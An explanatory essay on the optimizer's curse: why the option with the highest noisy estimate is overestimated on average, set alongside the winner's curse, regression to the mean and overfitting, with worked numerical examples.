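# The Optimizer's Curse: Why the Option That Looks Best Is Usually Overestimated

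## Estimates, errors and two meanings of "unbiased"

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named this statistical effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even if the people making the estimates are honest and don't tend to guess high. It affects any choice based on ranking options by a number that contains some error, such as a firm's choice of investments, a research team's choice of which drug to carry into the next trial, or a computer program's choice of its next action by predicted reward.

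*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduces the problem with an executive whose analysts have finished a long study and recommend an investment with a large expected value. She can find no fault in their work, but she remembers being disappointed by earlier recommendations that also had high estimates. She wonders whether she should lower the estimate for this one.

She might suspect her analysts of padding the figures or of not knowing their business, as many real executives do. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen 1992) cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, 80% of whom thought that investment proposals overstated future revenue. Asked why, 37% said the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. These are only opinions, though no doubt some sponsors do pad their proposals. Smith and Winkler argue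 that the executive's doubt would be justified even if nobody padded a proposal. Explaining why requires a few definitions, the hardest of which is "unbiased".

### True values, estimates and errors

The true value of an option, μ, is what the option is worth by the chooser's own standard. Smith and Winkler, in a passage reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), describe it as the expected value that analysts would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate, V, is what they find with the budget they have. For example, a consulting study that produces an estimate might cost $50,000, while working out the true value would cost millions.

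Some decision analysts object to the word "true" here. Smith and Winkler cite Tani, who pointed out in 1978 that an option's expected value depends on what the decision maker knows, so there is no single correct value for the estimate to match. That seems right, but it barely weakens the argument, which only requires that the estimate can differ from a better-informed one.

The true value is also different from the outcome. A sensible oil well can come up dry. The outcome is a random draw from a distribution whose average is μ, so one bad result says little about the quality of the estimate. Over many decisions the luck averages out, and what remains is the estimation error, V − μ. Here are three projects, with values in millions of dollars:

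| Project | True value μ | Estimate V | Error V − μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| B | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| C | 12 | 9 | −3 |

The errors average zero. Their typical size is measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean error. For these three errors it is about 2.9. Textbook examples usually assume that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Very large errors are rare under this assumption. If the standard deviation is $3 million, an estimate misses by more than $9 million about three times in a thousand.

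An executive who trusts the estimates will take project A, expecting $14 million and getting something worth $10 million.

### Unbiased is not the same as calibrated

When analysts call their estimates unbiased, they normally mean this:

E[V | μ] = μ

The E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "given". The estimates for all the projects whose true value is 10 average 10, and the same holds for any other true value.

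The executive needs an average that runs in the other direction. She never sees μ. She sees a 14 on a slide, and wants to know what projects with a 14 on the slide are worth. She can take the number at face value only if

E[μ | V] = V

An estimate with this property is calibrated. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 40% of the days for which she forecasts a 40% chance of rain. Gelman (2012), in *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*, writes this condition as an average given the forecast and contrasts it with the classical practice of averaging with the unknown true quantity held fixed.

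The two conditions sound interchangeable, and a small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a firm has 100 proposals on file. Eighty are worth nothing and twenty are worth $10 million each. Whatever the proposal, the analysts get its value exactly right half the time, come out $10 million too high a quarter of the time, and come out $10 million too low a quarter of the time. Their estimates are unbiased, since the errors cancel for good and worthless proposals alike. This is how the estimates fall:

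| Estimate ($ million) | Worthless proposals | Proposals worth 10 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 1.1 |
| −10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The average true value differs from the estimate in every row. If the executive approves everything with an estimate of 10 or more, she gets 35 projects with a combined forecast of $400 million and a combined true value of $150 million. The analysts can still defend their forecasts, because the forecast total and the true total across all 100 proposals are both $200 million. The offsetting $250 million of underestimates are all among the proposals she rejected, and firms rarely find out what their rejected projects would have earned.

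An estimate of 10 means so little here because worthless proposals outnumber good ones by four to one, so a 10 comes from a lucky error on a worthless proposal twice as often as from an accurate estimate of a good one. If eighty proposals were good and twenty were worthless, the proposals that the same analysts estimated at 10 using the same methods would be worth 8.9 on average. Changing the pool of proposals therefore changes how well calibrated the estimates are, even though they remain unbiased.

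I think this largely explains why analysts promise the property that the chooser has less use for.

An analyst can test a method on one project at a time without knowing about the rest of the pool. In Rasmusen's model, each staffer measures one new policy without knowing how the values of new policies are spread, while the boss knows the spread and discounts the measurements accordingly. In one example, the firm's current policy is worth 100, new policies are worth 90 on average, and both the true values and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 15. A new policy must then be measured at 110 to be worth 100 on average.

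Better analysts could not deliver both properties at once unless they stopped making errors altogether. The proof takes two lines. Averaging over the whole pool, unbiasedness implies E[Vμ] = E[μ²], and calibration implies E[Vμ] = E[V²]. If both hold, then

E[(V − μ)²] = E[V²] − 2E[Vμ] + E[μ²] = 0

The average squared error is zero, so there are no errors. (The argument assumes that these averages are finite.) Estimates that contain errors therefore can't have both properties. If the executive replaced each estimate with the average true value in its row, her new estimates would be calibrated but biased. A proposal worth $10 million would receive an estimate of about $4.4 million on average.

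### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, which was $4 million for project A. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. It was $2 million here, because project C was worth that much more than project A. Ben-Haim's notes, however, use "regret" for the gap between estimate and true value.

Overestimating the chosen option and choosing the wrong one can each happen without the other. If all three projects were worth exactly $10 million, no choice could be a mistake, yet the highest of three noisy estimates would usually exceed $10 million. Conversely, suppose a manager knows only that the 100 proposals are worth $2 million on average, so he estimates each at $2 million and picks one at random. His estimates are calibrated and his expected disappointment is zero, but on average he gives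 up $8 million compared with picking a good proposal.

Smith and Winkler simulated a case between these extremes. Three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and each estimate is unbiased, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures below come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a simulation error made those in the original paper too low. At Δ = 1 the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. The regret column follows from the same assumptions.

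| Gap between options, Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are identical, even though the choice then doesn't matter. Regret, the value lost by picking the wrong option, is low when the options are nearly identical or very different. It is highest in between, when the differences are large enough to matter but small enough for estimation errors to hide them.

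A better choice can even come with a large disappointment. Thaler (1988) gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire is likely to be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, therefore says that the curse lies in an over-optimistic forecast and not in a bad decision. That is fair when analysts measure every option equally well, but when some estimates are much noisier than others, the ranking can suffer too. A bad forecast can also lead to a bad decision when someone compares it with the value of an outside option. If the executive could put her money into a safe alternative worth $5 million, she would pass it up for a proposal estimated at $10 million, which is worth only $3.3 million on average.

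### Where the idea came from

Keith Brown described the effect before Smith and Winkler did, in a 1974 note on capital investment. In Thaler's summary, a firm that considers many projects and selects only a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if its projections are unbiased for the full set. Rasmusen traces work in corporate finance from Brown through the late 1970s and 1980s, including Miller's argument that managers should deliberately be cautious when they budget for new projects.

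J. Richard Harrison and James March came to the problem from the study of organizations. Their 1984 paper introduced "postdecision surprise", the outcome minus the estimate, which is disappointment with the sign reversed. They showed that decision makers should expect unpleasant surprises when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. In 2006, Smith and Winkler added the name "optimizer's curse", a general treatment for decision analysis, and a proposal to adjust estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the decision maker believed beforehand. They also complained that their field had not properly understood the problem.

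Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) were also working on this problem at the same time. In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, they imagine a country with two methods of teaching mathematics, where each school district will adopt whichever works better locally. Planners want to know which method to use in each district and what the national average score will be once every district has chosen. They treat these as separate problems. For the first, they measure regret, the shortfall from the best choice. For the second, they show that the natural forecast is too high because every district contributes the larger of two noisy averages.

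The journal received that manuscript in October 2003, well before Smith and Winkler's paper appeared. In July 2026, Gelman judged theirs the better of the two because it made a much stronger case that the problem matters. He also noted that each paper contained material the other lacked. Smith and Winkler had studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his group had studied many choices between two options. By his count, other authors had cited his paper three times in 20 years, and he suspected that its "dry-as-dust title" was partly to blame.

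## Why the option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average

Smith and Winkler's general result needs very few assumptions. Take n options with fixed true values, and suppose that every estimate is unbiased, so that V_i averages μ_i for each option i. The errors can follow almost any distribution. They can be larger for some options than for others, and they can be correlated. Someone then takes the option with the highest estimate. Call it c, for "chosen". The theorem is

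E[V_c − μ_c] ≥ 0

In other words, expected disappointment is never negative.

### The proof

The proof compares the chosen option with k, the truly best option. If several options tie for best, k can be any of them, as long as it is picked without using the estimates.

1. Option c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as large as V_k. This is true every time.
2. The average of V_c is therefore at least the average of V_k, which is μ_k because the estimate of k is unbiased.
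3. No option is worth more than k, so μ_k is at least as large as μ_c.

Together these steps give

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_k] = μ_k ≥ E[μ_c]

Ben-Haim and the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) prove the theorem with essentially this chain. Step 2 holds only on average. In the earlier example, Project C was the best of the three and was worth 12, but its estimate was only 9.

The chain uses unbiasedness only once, for option k. The analysts could underestimate every other option, and the winner would still disappoint on average.

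The inequality is strict if any other option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than k, because V_c is then sometimes larger than V_k and never smaller. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* correctly concludes that disappointment follows whenever a wrong choice is possible, but disappointment can also occur when every choice is right. If all the options are worth the same, the chosen option is still overestimated on average unless the estimates always tie.

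The theorem allows the chosen option to turn out better than estimated. If three options are equally good and their errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the highest estimate is too low only when all three errors are negative, which has a 1 in 8 chance of happening. With ten such options, the chance is 1 in 1,024.

A smaller example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose two options are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 14. The higher estimate is 14 if either option is overestimated, and 6 only if both are underestimated. If the errors are independent, it is 14 three times out of four, so it averages 12. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

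### Two sources of disappointment

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study organizations that test several treatments in a randomized experiment and adopt the one with the best average result. They point out that a simple identity links disappointment to regret:

V_c − μ_c = (V_c − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ_c)

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the highest true value of any option. The second is regret. In the earlier example, each bracket accounts for $2 million of project A's $4 million disappointment. By the proof above, neither bracket is negative on average.

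The mix depends on how far apart the options are. The table uses Smith and Winkler's three options again, spaced Δ apart, and splits their corrected disappointment figures into the two parts.

| Gap between options, Δ | Excess over the best true value | Regret | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 50% |
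| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 92% |

When the options are identical, all of the disappointment is excess. As the gap between them grows, the excess falls quickly, and from a gap of 0.8 onward, regret makes up most of the disappointment.

The split also suggests what went wrong in the original simulation, which Smith and Winkler don't explain in their correction. The disappointment figures they printed in 2006 match the excess column to within about 0.01 at every gap, so the simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the best true value instead of the chosen option's true value, which left out regret. The mistake made the effect appear to fade much faster than it does.

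### How large the effect gets

If all the options are equally good, regret is zero and the expected disappointment is the average of the largest of n errors. The figures in the middle column come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing this average for normal distributions.

| Number of equally good options, n | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | √(2 ln n) |
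|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.79 |

Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation of the estimates' errors converts them into money. If that standard deviation is $3 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will fall short of its estimate by $4.6 million on average, and the best-looking of a hundred by $7.5 million.

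These are also upper limits for options that are not equally good, because the chosen option's error can't be larger than the largest error among all n options. The highest estimate always has the largest error when the options are equally good, but a truly better option can be chosen with a smaller error when they differ.

The effect grows slowly as the list gets longer. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. The hundredth option has a 1% chance of having the highest estimate of the hundred, and when it wins, it usually wins by a small margin, because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. The chance that an error exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The largest of n errors should lie near the level that about one error in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n),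 where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, doubling the disappointment requires raising the number of options to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

The formula is exact only in the limit. For any finite number of options it's an upper bound, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof. Let M be the largest of n normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and let δ be any positive number. Then

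e^(δE[M]) ≤ E[e^(δM)] ≤ n·e^(δ²/2)

The first inequality is Jensen's again. The second replaces the largest of n positive terms with the sum of all n, each of which averages e^(δ²/2) for a normal error. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/δ + δ/2. The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The proof works even if the errors are not independent.

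As an estimate of the disappointment itself, the bound is poor for short lists. It's about 39% too high for ten options and still 15% too high for a thousand. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) quotes a more accurate version for independent errors:

√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n)

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For a thousand options, the extra term subtracts 0.45 and gives 3.27, close to the exact 3.24. The term shrinks so slowly that the simple formula is still noticeably too high for ten billion options.

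### Correlated errors and the spread of true values

In practice, the errors are often correlated. Smith and Winkler give two examples, reprinted by Ben-Haim. In one, the estimates for several strategies for a research project all use the same probability of technical success. In the other, several plans for developing an oil field all use the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If the shared figure is too high, it inflates every estimate.

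In the earlier example, two options are each worth 10 and each has an estimate of 6 or 14. When the errors are independent, the higher estimate averages 12, which is 2 too high. If the estimates are always high together or low together, both are 14 half the time and 6 half the time, so the higher estimate averages 10 and the bias disappears. If one estimate is always high when the other is low, the higher estimate is always 14, and the bias doubles to 4.

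If normal errors of equal size all have the same positive pairwise correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all the options and a part of its own. The common part moves every estimate by the same amount, so it can't affect which option has the highest estimate, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts contribute to the bias, which is √(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large, and ten equally good options produce an expected disappointment of 0.77 instead of 1.54.

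An oil company with a bad estimate of its reserves will have bad forecasts for all of its development plans, but choosing among the plans doesn't bias this shared error upward or downward.

Negative correlation makes the bias larger, but only slightly when there are many options. Although two errors can always have opposite signs, ten can't all be opposite to one another. The most negative correlation that all pairs of ten errors can share is −1/9, which raises the expected disappointment by only 5%. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* observes that independent normal errors are essentially the worst case for long lists.

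The spread of the true values matters as well. So far the true values have been fixed. Suppose instead that they come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the independent errors have standard deviation σ. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and the highest of 100 estimates lies on average 2.51 such units above the average option. Error accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the variation in the estimates, and, with normal distributions, for the same share of the winner's lead on average. The expected disappointment is therefore

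2.51 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 1, this is 2.51 if the options are all worth the same, 1.77 if their true values vary as much as the errors do, 0.79 if they vary three times as much, and 0.25 if they vary ten times as much. In that last case, a big gap between two estimates nearly always reflects a real difference. So a long list of options doesn't by itself imply a large bias, because the bias also depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences.

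### Why the errors don't cancel out

A commenter on Gelman's 2026 post had long been confused because the result seemed to violate the tower property, also called the law of iterated expectations. This law says that an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by how often each group occurs. If the error for every option averages zero, and the executive always chooses one of them, it seems that the error for her choice should average zero too.

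To see where this goes wrong, take three equally good options with independent normal errors and follow just one of them, B. It wins a third of the time. On those occasions its error averages +0.85. On the other occasions it averages −0.42. Weighted by how often each happens, these two averages cancel exactly:

1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × (−0.42) ≈ 0

The law holds for B and for the other two options. But the executive chooses B only when it has the highest estimate, and the errors that would cancel out its overestimates occur when she rejects it.

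If she had picked an option by drawing lots, her choice would have been unrelated to the errors, and she would have faced no bias. As the commenter worked out, the chosen option is itself random, because it depends on the estimates. In a passage quoted under the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning", which comes down to the difference between unbiased and calibrated estimates.

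The option with the highest estimate would be worth that estimate on average if each estimate were calibrated given all the estimates, and not just given itself.

### When the ranking is right and only the number is wrong

The option with the highest estimate is normally still the executive's best choice if the estimates are equally noisy and she has no other information that separates the options.

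Statisticians call such options exchangeable: before the estimates arrive, swapping the names of any two would make no difference to what she believes. Suppose that the average option is worth 5, that the true values and the independent errors are normal, and that both have the same standard deviation. An option's expected true value then lies halfway between its estimate and 5. Estimates of 14, 12 and 9 correspond to expected true values of 9.5, 8.5 and 7. All three numbers were too high, and the top one was the furthest off, but they were in the right order. The same formula applies to every option, and it always gives a higher value for a higher estimate, so it can't change the ranking. (It could if some estimates were noisier than others, since those would need a larger adjustment.)

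The argument depends on higher estimates being evidence of higher value. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, this holds for any distribution that the true values share. With other kinds of error, a higher estimate can be evidence of lower value. Suppose each option is worth either 0 or 3, and each estimate is exactly right, 10 too high or 10 too low. The estimates are unbiased if the two mistakes are equally likely. But an estimate of 10 can only belong to an option worth 0, and an estimate of 3 to an option worth 3, so choosing the 10 over the 3 means choosing the worse option.

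Berman and colleagues tested the uncorrected ranking and a range of methods for correcting the winner's estimate. They simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. To keep regret low, they recommend choosing by the raw averages whenever the treatments really differ. If the treatments are equally good, the choice makes no difference. Choosing this way uses all the data to decide which treatment is better. Splitting the data, with one half used to pick the winner and the other to estimate its value, removes the bias from the reported number but leaves less information for the choice.

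No single method gave the best estimate of the chosen treatment's value in every case. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting was the least biased. It picks a treatment using one half of the data and estimates its value using the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the treatments were far apart, the raw average did best because there was hardly any bias to remove. Corrections also tend to make the estimate noisier, so a corrected figure may be too uncertain to show whether a new version beats the existing one.

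Considering more options isn't a mistake either, although it increases the disappointment. In the model where true values vary as much as errors do (σ = τ = 1), going from 10 options to 100 raises the expected disappointment from 1.09 to 1.77, but it raises the expected true value of the chosen option by the same amount.

### When nobody compares a list

The same bias arises when there are infinitely many options, as when an investor uses a computer program to find the way of dividing her money among 40 assets that has the lowest estimated risk. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) shows that when a program picks the decision that performs best on a sample of data, the decision looks better on that sample than it really is, again by Jensen's inequality. In one of the paper's tests, with 40 assets and 100 observations, the chosen portfolios looked less risky on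 the sample than they were.

The proof for a list carries over as long as the program finds the highest estimate. The size of the bias is another matter, because n is infinite and the √(2 ln n) bound is no help. A simple case shows what takes its place. Suppose the true value of a setting x is −x²/2, so that the best setting is 0. The estimate has a random tilt:

V(x) = −x²/2 + εx

where ε averages zero. The error at any fixed x is εx, so every estimate is unbiased. But the estimate peaks at x = ε, where it equals +ε²/2, while the true value there is −ε²/2. The disappointment is ε², half of it excess over the best true value and half of it regret.

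If the program adjusts d settings of this kind at once, each with its own tilt of the same typical size, the expected disappointment is d times the variance of ε. Adjusting forty settings therefore produces forty times the expected disappointment of adjusting one, even though a single setting already offers infinitely many options.

Gradient ascent, the standard way to search such a space, starts at one point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the estimate rises fastest. It doesn't compare finished options, and it may stop at a peak below the highest one, so step 1 of the proof doesn't strictly apply, but the bias still appears. In the example above, a program that starts at x = 0 begins with no error. Once it has covered a fraction f of the distance to ε, its error is fε², which is positive whether the tilt was upward or downward. The error grows with every step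 because the slope that the program climbs is partly the slope of the error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example in which every policy has the same true value, so no method of choosing could produce a gain. When the same model is used to select a policy and evaluate it, the model still predicts a gain.

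## How the effect differs from the winner's curse, regression to the mean and overfitting

A firm that competes with others to buy an asset can be disappointed by its purchase even if it never compared that asset with another. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Gelman agrees that it is mathematically similar to the optimizer's curse. Many authors use the two names interchangeably, and often confuse both effects with regression to the mean and overfitting. In all four, a measurement makes something look better than it is, but they arise under different conditions and have different remedies.

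### One oil lease, many bidders

Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the winner's curse in a 1971 paper on bidding for oil leases. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had once won everything it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three were supposed to prevent a repeat. They found that the whole industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than it intended. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap, investments in the Gulf had returned less than savings at the local credit union.

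Their explanation starts with several companies submitting sealed bids for one oil tract. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, which makes this a common value auction, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts' estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company that overestimated the most.

Suppose the tract is worth 10 and five companies make unbiased estimates of its value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The largest of the five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 12.3. The textbook chapter *The Winner’s Curse and Linkage* gives a 97% chance that the highest of five estimates is too high. If every company bids its full estimate, the winner loses 2.3 on average.

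*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) also applies the term to a milder case, in which the winner makes a profit but the tract is worth less than its experts estimated. If all five companies bid 3 below their estimates, then on average the winner earns 0.7 and the tract is worth 2.3 less than the winner estimated. This milder version is the one that resembles the optimizer's curse.

### What rivals change

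An executive choosing among five projects that are all worth 10, with the same errors in her estimates, would also overestimate her choice by 2.3 on average. But one team estimates all her projects, while in the auction many teams estimate the same object. She also doesn't pay more for a project because its estimate is high. The winning oil company does, and the seller gains the amount the company overpays.

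The rivals also know things that the winner doesn't. The average of all five estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.9, so the winner would learn a lot from seeing the other four. A bidder can't see them before it bids, but it can infer that if its bid wins, the other estimates were probably lower. A sensible bidder therefore values the tract on the assumption that its bid will win, and bids less than its original estimate.

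How much less depends on the number of rivals. Thaler explains that having more rivals is a reason to bid lower, because the winner's overestimate is larger, but also a reason to bid higher, because there is more competition. The table shows the net effect in the example. The calculation assumes that the companies have no idea of the tract's value before making their estimates, and that each maximizes its expected profit and expects the others to do the same.

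| Number of bidders | Winner's average overestimate | Winner's average profit | Amount to bid below one's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

How rivals bid matters as much as how many there are. Suppose one of the five companies has read the 1971 paper and bids 2.3 below its estimate, while the other four bid their full estimates. The cautious company wins about 3.5% of the time, and only when its estimate is exceptionally high. When it wins, on average its estimate is 13.7, it pays 11.4, and it still loses 1.4.

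Thaler suggests that a company in this position may do best by explaining the problem to its competitors so that they lower their bids too. The three engineers did this by publishing. *Bidding Rings and the Winner’s Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) shows that fear of the curse can also stop companies from bidding at all. By contrast, the right correction to the executive's estimates depends on the errors in them and on the pool of projects, not on what anyone else does.

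### Whether people correct for it

It's hard to tell from oil auctions whether companies make this mistake. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay* reports that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five leases. But a company can't know the second-highest bid in advance, and Thaler concedes that these figures don't prove anyone irrational.

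The profit figures are also disputed. One study that Thaler cites put the average loss on 1,223 Gulf leases at $192,128 per lease. Another, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the companies made money overall, though 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, mentions a more cynical reading, that oil companies complain about the curse to coordinate on lower bids.

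In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983), Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had 419 MBA students bid on containers of coins and on paper clips with an assigned value. Each lot was worth $8, which the students didn't know. Each of the 12 classes took part in four sealed-bid auctions, in groups of 4 to 26 bidders, and got no feedback until the end. The students also wrote down their best estimate of each lot's value and a range they were 90% sure contained it.

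The students' estimates averaged $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01, and the winner lost money in 26 of the 48 auctions. The students mostly bid below their own estimates, but they hardly adjusted for the width of their range or the number of rivals, though both should have mattered. Widening the range by a dollar lowered the bid by three cents, and the number of rivals had no detectable effect.

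Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that the average winning bid was sensitive to a handful of extremely high bids. Kagel and his colleagues tested whether experience would fix the problem by giving bidders a cash balance and showing them the results after every auction. Over the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, when fully rational bidding would have earned $1.90, and 41% of them went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience made money against two or three rivals but lost money against five or six, because they bid more aggressively when they should have been more cautious. Construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students.

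I find these later experiments more convincing than the original one because overbidding was too common to be explained by a few reckless students. In the later experiments, 82% of the high bids by inexperienced bidders exceeded the item's expected value given that the bidder had the highest estimate.

Cursed equilibrium is the standard model of people who make this mistake. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, assume that each person correctly predicts how often others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ measures the size of the mistake, from 0 for full rationality to 1 for ignoring this dependence entirely.

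Their example is a used car priced at $1,000. Half of such cars are worthless, and the rest are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind he has, so he will sell only a worthless one, and a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with a given χ thinks the car has a χ/2 chance of being good, which makes it worth $1,500χ to her, so she buys if χ is above 2/3. In the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analyzed, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fit the data better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment.

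*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares two strategically equivalent auctions, one with an uncertain value and one with an uncertain probability of winning a prize. People bid significantly more when the value was uncertain. Failing to consider what rivals know should affect both auctions equally, so some of the overbidding probably comes from how people estimate values.

Cursed equilibrium also can't explain the optimizer's curse. It makes the same predictions as full rationality when nobody's payoff depends on what others know, and an executive choosing alone among her own projects has no rivals whose actions she could misread.

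### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean requires only an imperfect measurement and an extreme reading, not a choice among options. Suppose a group of patients has an average blood pressure of 130. Their true values have a standard deviation of 12, and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 8, both normally distributed. True differences then account for 69% of the variation in readings. A patient with a reading of 160 has a true value of about 151 on average, and a second reading will also average about 151. This holds even if the doctor sees only one patient. Low readings regress upward in the same way, so patients with a reading of 100 have a true value of about 109 on average.

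The optimizer's curse is an average effect over all the choices someone makes. An executive who receives one project a year and always accepts it will be disappointed in the years when the estimate is high and pleasantly surprised when it is low. If the estimates are unbiased, the disappointments and surprises cancel out, so she experiences regression to the mean without the optimizer's curse.

With several projects, the two effects can work in opposite directions. In the earlier pool, the average option is worth 5 and the true values vary as much as the errors do. If this year's estimates are 4, 2 and 1, the top option is worth 4.5 on average. The executive should therefore expect it to beat its estimate by half a unit, even though the options she picks for their high estimates fall short of those estimates on average over the years.

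Unlike regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse can also be proved without a mean to regress toward, because the proof treats the true values as fixed.

### Overfitting

Overfitting occurs when the options are fitted models and the estimate is their score on the data used to choose them. Someone who fits a curve to data picks, from infinitely many curves, the one with the smallest error on those data. Iyengar and colleagues describe the optimizer's curse as related to overfitting in machine learning.

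For ordinary least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, the size of the effect is known exactly. Suppose someone fits a curve with d coefficients to n observations with noise of variance σ², and the right curve is among the candidates. The average squared errors are then

- on the data used for fitting: σ²(1 − d/n)
- on new observations at the same points: σ²(1 + d/n)

The right curve would have an error of σ² on new data. With 10 coefficients, 100 observations and σ² = 1, the fitted curve has an error of 0.9 on the data used to fit it and 1.1 on new data. Half of this gap of 0.2 is the amount by which the fitted curve looks better than the right curve really is, and the other half is regret, the amount by which it is really worse than the right curve. The program that adjusts settings with a random tilt has the same split. With 10 coefficients and only 10 observations, the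 fitted curve passes through every point, and its error on new data is 2.

People also say that a model overfits when a simpler one would do better on new data. An inflated score doesn't imply that a simpler model would do better. A curve with 10 coefficients can score higher on the data it was fitted to than on new data, and still predict new data better than a straight line that misses a real bend.

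Testing a single fitted model on new data gives an unbiased score, but the best score from fifty models tested on the same data is biased upward. Reporting only that score is one way benchmark scores become inflated.

### Cases that mix the effects

Five interviewers each score eight candidates, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2. There are many estimators here, as in an auction, but they aren't bidding against each other. If the panel averages its scores and hires the top candidate, this is the ordinary optimizer's curse with smaller errors. For eight equally good candidates, the expected disappointment is about 1.3. If the panel instead hires whichever candidate received the highest score from any one interviewer, it takes the largest of 40 errors, and expected disappointment rises to 4.3. (If candidates rehearse for the interview until the scores no longer reflect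 their ability, that is a case of Goodhart's law, in which targeting a measure makes it less reliable.)

A trader tests 50 worthless rules for picking stocks on five years of prices. Each rule's yearly return, compared with the market, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the rules' results are independent, the best one will on average have beaten the market by about 10 points a year over the five years. This is both overfitting and the optimizer's curse, because the rules are models and their past returns are the estimates. In the sixth year, the winning rule matches the market on average, which is regression to the mean. The winner's curse doesn't apply, because nobody bid against the trader for the rule. The bias depends on how many rules he tried, so hiding the other 49 from investors doesn't change it.

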